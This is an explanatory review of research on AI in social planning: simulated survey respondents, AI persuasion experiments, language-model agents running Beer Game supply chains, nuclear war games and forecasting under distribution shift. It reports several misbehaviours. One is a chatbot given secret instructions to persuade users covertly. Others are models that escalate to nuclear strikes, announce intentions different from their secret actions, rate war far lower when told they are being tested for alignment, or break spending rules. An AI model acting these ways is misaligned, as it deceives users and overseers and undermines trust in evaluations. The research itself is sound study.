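A planner can ask a model to answer as each person a policy would affect, with and without the policy, and compare the answers, instead of asking it to predict the policy's effect directly. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans. GPT-4, a 2023 model, answered as simulated members of the public who had seen different messages, and the researchers calculated 469 effects from the differences between its answers.

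The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as much as people's combined forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. In 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

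A high correlation means that the model ranks the effects well, even if their sizes are wrong. For example, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley. A planner could halve the predictions, but would first have to check against real experiments that the exaggeration is the same everywhere. The model is therefore more useful for choosing which of ten messages to try than for deciding whether any of them is worth the money. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

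Effects that depend on circumstances are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a tax cut might encourage spending among people with debts but not among people with savings. Planners need to know about interactions to choose whom a policy should target.

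Simulated answers can also look realistic and still give the wrong effect. Suppose a message raises real support for a policy from 50 to 52 per cent. A simulation that gives 51 per cent both with and without the message is within a point of the truth each time, but shows no effect. If another simulation gives 60 and 62 per cent, it is ten points too high each time but gets the effect right.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compares three small language models with two ordinary statistical methods, using data from an experiment on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The language models' errors were only 7 per cent larger for individual answers, but about twice as large for the effects of 11 interventions (roughly 9 percentage points against 4). The estimated effects were not reliably more accurate in countries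 where the simulated answers were more realistic. When the researchers chose instructions that made the answers more realistic, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

The errors were largest for what people did, rather than what they believed. Among real people, believing in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action. The correlation was 0.39 among people simulated by one of the models, and 0.75 when the model first reasoned from a psychological theory. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do, so a planner relying on them would expect changing people's minds to change their behaviour, when it may not.

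Models also tend to miss how much people differ. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models in place of human participants. In one of the original experiments, people ordered too little stock of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones. The models reproduced most of the main findings, but the spread of their answers often differed from that of people's answers, particularly at the extremes.

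This matters when a plan depends on extremes. If half of a supplier's customers order 20 units and half order 80, the average order is 50, but a simulation in which everyone orders 50 would leave the supplier unprepared for the large orders. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap by adjusting how randomly the models chose their words. They used older models and deliberately left reasoning features off, so newer systems may do better.

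### Simulated populations

Some researchers now build populations of simulated people who can influence one another. Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, then asked the models to answer a social survey as each person. The models were 85 per cent as accurate as the people were when they reproduced their own answers two weeks later, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. For example, if a person repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a model at that level would match 68 per cent of the person's original answers. Another project, OASIS, simulated a social network with a million members.

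A simulation can reproduce how often each person makes each choice and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first person repeats their choice. If the second cannot see it, they also repeat their own, and the two match half the time. Suppose that when the second person can see the first's choice, real people copy it, so the pair always match, while simulated people do the opposite, so the pair never match. Each person still picks 1 half the time in both versions, so a check on individuals would find nothing wrong. Yet the simulation predicts that letting the second person see the first's choice makes matches less common, when it makes them more common.

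Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can predict the effect of an intervention, using 30 classic social experiments. When asked directly which way an intervention would push the result, the best model scored 0.847. When simulated participants acted out the experiment and interacted, the best score was 0.453. The simulations did worse when more steps separated the intervention from the result. Models seem to have learned a good deal about how people respond, perhaps because their training data described these very experiments, but they cannot yet reproduce those responses by simulating the participants. For now, asking a model directly may be cheaper and more accurate than running a simulation.

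The computation required is a further obstacle. One run of *SocioVerse2* (2026) needed about 275,000 calls to a language model to simulate 19,235 people over only 15 time steps. The paper warns that differences between simulated scenarios hold only under the model's assumptions, and that claims about real effects need outside evidence. Such evidence is often missing. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) argues that the field is growing too fast for its validation standards to keep up, and reports 4,200 search results for the first three months of 2026.

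Simulated people are least reliable in unfamiliar settings, where they would be most useful to a planner. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that language-model methods for predicting behaviour could fail badly, or even predict the reverse of the true relationship, under new experimental conditions that the usual checks did not cover. Language models also tend to predict public opinion most accurately for richer, Western and English-speaking countries, according to *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*.

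### How much AI can change people's minds

Persuasion experiments measure a planner's influence directly, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The table shows the average change in agreement, compared with the change among people who chatted about something non-political.

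| Persuader | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

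The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the political experiments after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A planner trying to hold public opinion in place would therefore need to keep repeating these conversations.

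People in these studies had agreed to talk about the chosen subject, whereas in ordinary life the persuader first has to bring it up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group got a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

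The researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. The eight weeks of covert argument moved the result by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95 per cent interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero on this measure. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

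The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage one. The rarity of mentions explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who received the argument was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark may persuade less than a sustained argument, and a typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

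The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as much as the AI's influence did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 after several months.

A company that wanted more influence could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Users rated even the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Special training in persuasion might achieve more than the hidden instructions did, and Velez and colleagues note that even a small shift could matter in a close election. But they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. Neither study had opposing AI systems try to persuade the same person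 about the same subject. In a real campaign they might, and some of their influence would then cancel out.

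## AI agents running simulated supply chains and international crises

A planner that steers a society by feedback has to act repeatedly, often while other people do the same. Researchers study whether AI can do this by having language model agents play games. These agents are language models that take a series of actions, such as placing orders, towards a goal. Supply-chain games are especially useful because every mistake has a cost, so it is easy to compare agents with people and with simple formulas.

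### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s, has four firms in a line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every firm ships beer to its customer and decides how much to order from the next firm up the line, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Deliveries take weeks. The players cannot talk to each other and only the retailer sees what the public buys, so the other firms must judge demand from the orders they receive. Firms pay for every case they hold in stock, and usually more for every case they owe a customer.

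In a simplified example, the public has bought 4 cases a week for months, each firm has 12 cases in stock, and goods arrive two weeks after a firm orders them. The public then starts buying 5 cases a week. Each firm orders what its own customer just ordered, plus enough to bring its stock back to 12.

| Week | Public buys | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
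|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 24 | 52 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 44 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In week 1 the retailer receives 4 cases, sells 5 and ends up with 11. It orders 6 cases, 5 to replace its sales and 1 to refill the shelf. The wholesaler cannot tell that the sixth case is a one-off. Its stock falls to 10, so it orders 8. The distributor and the factory reason the same way, so the distributor orders 12 and the factory brews 20.

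The firms then make things worse by ignoring what they have already ordered. In week 2 the factory runs out and owes the distributor 16 cases, which puts it 28 below its target. It brews 24 + 28 = 52 cases, although 20 more will be ready the following week. In week 3 it brews another 44, although the 52 are on their way. An increase of one case a week in what the public buys has left the factory with 81 cases in stock and no orders by week 5.

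To avoid this, a firm can use an order-up-to rule, which means counting the goods on their way together with its stock and ordering just enough to bring the total back to a fixed level. Before the change, each firm had 12 cases in stock and 8 on the way. If every firm orders enough to return to that total of 20, each orders exactly 5 cases a week and its stock settles at 10.

The growth of small swings in customer demand into large swings in orders further up the chain is called the bullwhip effect. John Sterman reproduced it in a controlled experiment in 1989 and found that players did not fully count the goods they had already ordered. He described their behaviour with the formula

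order = expected demand + α × (S − stock − β × goods on order).

Here S is the level the player aims for, α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the weight given to goods on order. The table uses an α of 1 and a β of 0. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports that Sterman's players had an average α of 0.26 and β of 0.34, so they closed gaps slowly but counted only about a third of the goods on order. In 2006 Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found that the effect persisted even when every player knew how likely each level of demand was.

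### Cheaper than people, but erratic

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model agent in charge of each firm in a simulated supply chain. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Among newer models, without any special training, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model, were 77 per cent lower.

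These averages hide large differences between runs. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical demand and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

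Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may order 8 cases in one run and 10 in the next. The difference changes the agent's stock and therefore its next order, and its supplier responds to both orders. As a result, the differences in orders between runs were larger further up the chain and later in the game. This happened even when the public bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand were not the only cause.

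The researchers asked the model for each order 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, but this did not help, and costly extremes remained. They concluded that the models had no stable ordering policy, so repeated questions often reproduced the same faulty reasoning.

Training on the game worked much better. Qwen-3 4B played many simulated games with randomly generated demand. After each batch, the training algorithm compared the costs that followed each order with the costs for the same firm in the same week of parallel games, and made the orders that led to lower costs more likely. All four firms used the same model, which learned from the results in all four positions. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. The successful method therefore needs cost data from the whole chain, which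 independent firms may not want to share.

Capping the agents' spending at twice the total customer demand also helped, reducing the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22 per cent and its highest cost by 45 per cent. But a real firm does not know total demand in advance, and a cap that is too tight would stop it from responding to a genuine surge.

### Short-sighted ordering

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two that reason at length before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Each set-up played a 20-period Beer Game 32 times, with demand drawn at random from 0 to 8 (a variance of 6.7). The median variance of the agents' orders ranged from 12.3 for DeepSeek-R1 to 23.1 for GPT-4.1, against 20.5 and 30.9 for people in two earlier experiments. The reasoning models' orders varied less than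 people's but still more than demand. All the models gave too little weight to goods on order, as people do. A simple formula that tracked recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

Giving a reasoning model to just one of the three firms above the retailer lowered that firm's costs but raised the chain's total cost. Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behaviour, though the game rewarded each agent for minimising its own costs. Letting every firm see the others' stocks and backlogs reduced the swings. Total cost was lowest when all four firms shared this information and used reasoning models.

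However, extra information can make agents perform worse. In Long and colleagues' experiments, telling the agents what the public had bought that week cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. But when the more advanced models also received five weeks of history and an analysis of it, they did worse than with that week's figure alone.

### Reacting to a typhoon warning

Joo and colleagues tested four newer models in a simulated supply chain where an importer receives its goods through a port. On day 11, a warning gives a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 per cent or lowers it to 30. These probabilities are accurate, so the agents only have to decide how much extra to order.

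The chain needs little extra stock. It sells 4 units a day on average, so the expected loss of deliveries is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. Over 1,000 simulated sequences of demand, the best version of the order-up-to rule added 3 units, half the expected loss, to the importer's target and left the other targets unchanged. This reduced the chain's average cost by about 1 per cent.

The table shows results for the ten demand sequences the agents faced. Both rules here add the full expected loss to the importer's target. The "human-like rule" is Sterman's formula with his players' average values.

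| Who places the orders | Cost with port open and no warning | Change in average cost due to warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | −6 |

In normal conditions, all four models beat the human-like rule and none beat the order-up-to rule. The comparison slightly favours the order-up-to rule, because the researchers had tuned its targets on 400 other demand sequences. The researchers also chose how the human-like rule responds to the warnings, so its results don't show how people would react to them.

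Warnings raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand sequences, while the smaller increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Every model except Terra ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as a rule that covered the expected loss. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port does not supply them directly. This could drain the importer's stock just before the port closed. In the worst case, the warning tripled the backlog at Sonnet's importer. Sonnet also gave less weight to goods already on order than Sterman's players had, and its importer ordered more during the closure, when nothing could arrive.

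The researchers used the models' low reasoning setting and a single set of instructions, so the results may understate what the models can do, especially with tools for calculating the order-up-to rule. For routine restocking, though, a firm might as well use the rule directly and use the agent only for information that the rule cannot take into account.

### Breaking rules and colluding

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested whether a disruption would lead agents to break rules or collude. Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, ran a chain of four companies for 12 periods. In half of the games, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. The software blocked and recorded any attempt to order more than a truckload or spend money a company did not have. Companies could post public messages, but the rules prohibited side payments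 and agreements that hurt customers.

Agents broke the enforced rules in only 9 of 864 decisions, nearly always by ordering more than they could afford. None proposed a side payment. These results are weak evidence that the agents would behave well when unobserved, because their instructions included a notice that the software recorded violations. They also had no way to transfer money in the game, and Amar searched for collusion by keyword, which could have missed subtler proposals.

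The chain as a whole worked less well. The variance of retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and for suppliers it was 13 to 179 times. Agents often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although ordering in bulk saved no money. An order-up-to rule also amplified the variance, by 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier, partly because this version kept revising its demand estimate and its target. Delays and limited information can therefore produce large swings even when every company follows a sensible-looking rule. Every chain run by agents still met at least 94 per cent of customer demand.

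Amar's most useful finding is that a few games can prove very little. GPT-6 Luna played the fire games twice with the same customer demand. In one game, the supplier's orders varied 8 times as much as demand in the first run and 134 times as much in the second. The fire appeared to make the factory's swings about six times larger in one set of games but made almost no difference in the other. Some early results were also wrong because the software treated a failed call to the model as a decision to order nothing.

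Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) tried to vary human oversight in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*. They ran 240 ten-week Beer Games, instructing one agent at a time to consult a supervisor more or less often. Greater autonomy was associated with lower costs for distributors and higher costs for retailers, with no clear effect on the other two firms. But the supervisor was code that approved every request, so the experiment could not show whether a person would have caught a bad order.

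Researchers can replay a game with the same demand and change one thing at a time, which makes games useful for studying instability, delay and interactions between agents. Games don't reliably show how much a company would save by using agents. A real company has thousands of products and some inaccurate records, which would make an agent's job harder. It also has staff who might call a customer to check whether an order for 52 cases was a mistake.

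### Language models in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at once, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

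At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation replaced its action with a more extreme one, as it sometimes did to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

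GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It usually showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of the eight that had one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The other models had learned to expect restraint, and their forecasts, though fairly accurate on average, failed when they mattered most. On the final turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast that it would stop short of one.

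Escalation rates also depend heavily on a game's rules. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game played by 15 models, the dominant pattern was a rush for nuclear weapons, largely because players launched in secret and at the same time. The instructions also emphasized winning.

Comparing rates across versions of the same game is therefore more informative than looking at the rate in any one version. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games in which four models repeatedly chose whether to attack. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacked.

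| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |

These results match standard game theory. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round. This removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. The models may have learned this argument from textbooks, so their behaviour does not show that governments would follow it.

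### How much the model and the wording matter

AI models differ in their advice on nuclear policy, and the same model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible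 nuclear strike made three models recommend nuclear options more often.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the question began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models gave lower ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Before this sentence was added, the chance of winning had the greatest influence on 17 of the models. Afterwards, civilian casualties had the greatest influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian casualties. A government that openly tests an AI adviser may therefore see more caution than it would get in use, although the result does not prove that any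 model was being deceptive.

Language can also affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models decided the last move of a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

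### Comparing war-gaming models with people

There is much less evidence on how people would play the same games. An earlier war game, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, had five models play eight countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. But neither this war game nor Payne's tournament had people play the same scenarios, so we cannot tell whether the models or the scenarios caused the results.

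*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared how teams drawn from 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the US and China with how language models simulated those teams' responses. The models and the teams agreed considerably overall but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices could be more aggressive. Describing the players to the models as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. Models with this weakness would be of little use for predicting how a particular leader would react. However, the tested models are now old, and newer ones in Payne's games formed distinct and mostly accurate pictures of their opponents.

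Even if models closely matched the experts, the game would still differ from a real crisis, because nobody in a war game can be killed or lose office. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it. Games in which models decide alone leave out the officials who could question or ignore that advice.

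## What happens to forecasting models when conditions change

The rules of a game stay the same from the first turn to the last, but a planner's forecasts have to remain useful when the world changes. Distribution shift comes in two kinds. A model's inputs can take unfamiliar values while still affecting the outcome in the same way, or the relation between the inputs and the outcome can itself change. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, then

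P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

The first kind of shift changes P(x), and the second changes P(y | x).

Suppose a country uses 50 gigawatts of electricity on a working day at 20 degrees, and one more gigawatt for each degree above that. A model learns this rule from years of data with temperatures up to 35 degrees. In a record heatwave of 42 degrees, it forecasts 72 gigawatts. This may be too high. If most air conditioners are already running at full power at 38 degrees, demand stops rising at 68 gigawatts. A different model, which averages the most similar past days, can't forecast more than 65 gigawatts, the highest demand in its records. Both models still correctly forecast 55 gigawatts for a day of 25 degrees.

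Now suppose the government closes offices and factories, and demand falls by a fifth at every temperature. On a 25-degree day the country uses 44 gigawatts, but both models still forecast 55. They fitted the old data perfectly, but the rule they learned no longer holds. A warning system that looked for unusual temperatures would not detect the change, because the weather is still normal.

The kind of shift depends partly on which inputs a model has. If the model's inputs also included the number of people going to work, a lockdown would appear as an extreme value of that input, much as a heatwave appears as an extreme temperature. Its estimate of the effect would still be a guess, because no earlier year contained such a value.

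### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The Covid lockdowns of 2020 tested how well forecasts of electricity demand hold up when conditions change on real grids. Studies of the lockdowns are dated, because they used methods that were standard before 2025, but few other shifts are as well documented. Their error figures are percentages of actual demand, averaged over the test period.

*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) compared how well three types of neural network forecast Portugal's electricity demand a day ahead. In 2019 the best versions had errors of 2.00 per cent (N-BEATS), 2.09 per cent (LSTM) and 2.24 per cent (TCN). The researchers then retrained them with an extra year of data and tested them on 2020. Errors rose in spring and summer, even though the networks received at least the latest week of actual demand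 before each forecast. TCN, the least accurate in 2019, lost much less accuracy than the others. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the old patterns less closely and so relied on them less. That is plausible, but the study tested only one network of each type in one pandemic, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tried to repair a forecasting model during the lockdown. All three work for the electricity company EDF, whose main forecasting models add up separate effects for the day of the week, the temperature, the time of year and recent demand. They trained a model of this kind on data from 2012 to August 2019.

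| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, told the date of the break | n/a | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Adjustment from Italy only | n/a | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Adjustment from Italy, then from French data | n/a | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Weighted mix of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

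A Kalman filter updates estimates as new data arrive. Here it gives each effect in the model a multiplier and tracks the uncertainty in each one. It forecasts demand with the current multipliers, then shifts them in the direction that would have reduced the error once the actual figure is known. The new figure also reduces the uncertainty in the multipliers. The filter can then add a little uncertainty back, in case conditions have changed since.

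With a single multiplier, the share of each error that the filter corrects is

gain = u / (u + v),

where u is the uncertainty about the multiplier and v is the random variation in demand from day to day, both expressed as variances. Suppose that normal demand is 100 and a lockdown cuts it to 80. The table compares two fixed gains.

| Gain | Forecast after one day of lockdown | Forecast after seven days | Forecast after a single odd day at 80 |
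|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98 | 89.6 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 80.2 | 90 |
| Actual demand | 80 | 80 | 100 |

With the high gain, the forecast catches up within a week of the start of the lockdown, but it is also 10 too low after an unusual day that doesn't signal a lasting change. The low gain avoids that error but leaves the forecast almost 10 too high a week into the lockdown.

Years of stable data make u very small, so the basic French filter hardly reacted, and its error in the first month was 4.81 per cent. Obst and colleagues then raised u sharply for 16 March, when conditions changed, and this cut the error to 2.79 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from people supplying the date of the change.

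Everyone knew when the lockdown began, but a forecasting system has to detect unannounced shifts from its own errors. Suppose its daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt. An alarm that sounds when an error exceeds 2 gigawatts in either direction will sound falsely about 17 times a year. Raising the threshold to 3 gigawatts reduces this to about once a year, but if demand then shifts by 2 gigawatts, the alarm will take about six days to sound on average instead of two.

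### Borrowing from Italy and from Saturdays

Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to help forecast French electricity demand. They fitted a similar model to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019, then updated it with data from the end of February 2020 onwards. They recorded how each coefficient changed, scaled the changes to the size of French demand, and added them to the French model. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for a version of the Kalman filter that accounted for the break.

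The borrowed adjustment later made the forecasts worse. Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's error was 6.09 per cent, nearly twice that of the unadjusted model. Correcting the adjusted model with French data as they arrived solved this problem.

Demand during the lockdown also looked like demand on a Saturday. A model that treated every day as a Saturday did badly on its own, with an error of 6.09 per cent in the first month, because its forecasts were too low. But the other methods' forecasts were too high, so including it in a weighted mix reduced the mix's error from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent. This was still twice the mix's error before the lockdown. The researchers also gave their models the actual temperatures, whereas an operator would have had only a weather forecast.

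The same idea helped in New York. In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, Wang and Wang (2021) trained three neural networks on data from before the state's stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020.

| Training data | Error across the three networks |
|---|---|
| All earlier days, tested before the order | 2.8 to 3.2% |
| All earlier days, tested in the ten weeks after | 4.5 to 5.3% |
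| Earlier weekends only, same ten weeks | 3.9 to 4.1% |
| Earlier weekends plus each new week, same ten weeks | 4.0 to 4.3% |

Discarding all the weekday data improved the forecasts, because those data reflected routines that had stopped. Retraining every week brought no further gain overall, and it greatly increased the errors in the seventh week, after the networks had learned from the sixth. Wang and Wang did not explain why. Replacing the weather data with the daily numbers of Covid cases and deaths raised the errors to between 5.4 and 8.1 per cent, so data about the crisis did not necessarily help.

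Outside these experiments, forecasters mostly coped. Kazmi and Tao's *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts* examined the published forecasts of grid operators in 16 European countries and found that most operators brought their errors back down within days or weeks. The exception was Spain, whose forecasts were among the most accurate in normal times but whose errors rose more than almost any other country's and stayed high. This did not happen in Italy and France, which had comparable lockdowns. The operators keep their methods private, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the models and how much from staff correcting them by hand.

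### Flu searches and empty shelves

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is an older case in which the relation changed without any announcement. It used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, and it was faster than the official count, which took about two weeks. David Lazer and three colleagues showed in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, the estimates were sometimes double the official figure.

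Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons for the failure. Google had picked its search terms from 50 million candidates to match 1,152 data points, so some terms probably tracked winter instead of flu. Google had also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could produce more flu searches for the same amount of flu. A forecast based only on the official figures from two weeks earlier was more accurate than Google's, and combining those figures with Google's estimates was more accurate still. Google could have avoided much of the error by regularly correcting its estimates against the official figures, which came out every week. It stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

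Shops have a harder problem, because their records show sales, not demand. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week. In a panic its customers want 300, but it has only 120, and the following week it has none, so its records show sales of 120 and then 0. A model retrained on these figures will forecast very low demand, just when the shop should be ordering more. When supplies return, customers have full cupboards and may buy fewer than 100. A power company has this problem only during a blackout, because its meters record what people use.

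In March 2020, the American grocery delivery company Instacart could no longer reliably predict which products shops would have in stock. According to Fortune magazine, a measure of the predictions' accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent, and engineers had to retrain the model on more recent data. Training on a shorter history lets a model adapt faster, but it also causes more false alarms, as a high gain does.

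### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Record storms follow the same laws of physics as ordinary weather, so they test whether a model can handle unfamiliar inputs. Weather models that learn from past data might still fail this test, because they could learn a rule that works only for ordinary weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with the AI model FourCastNet. They trained some versions on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and others on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then used both sets of versions to forecast 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest kind.

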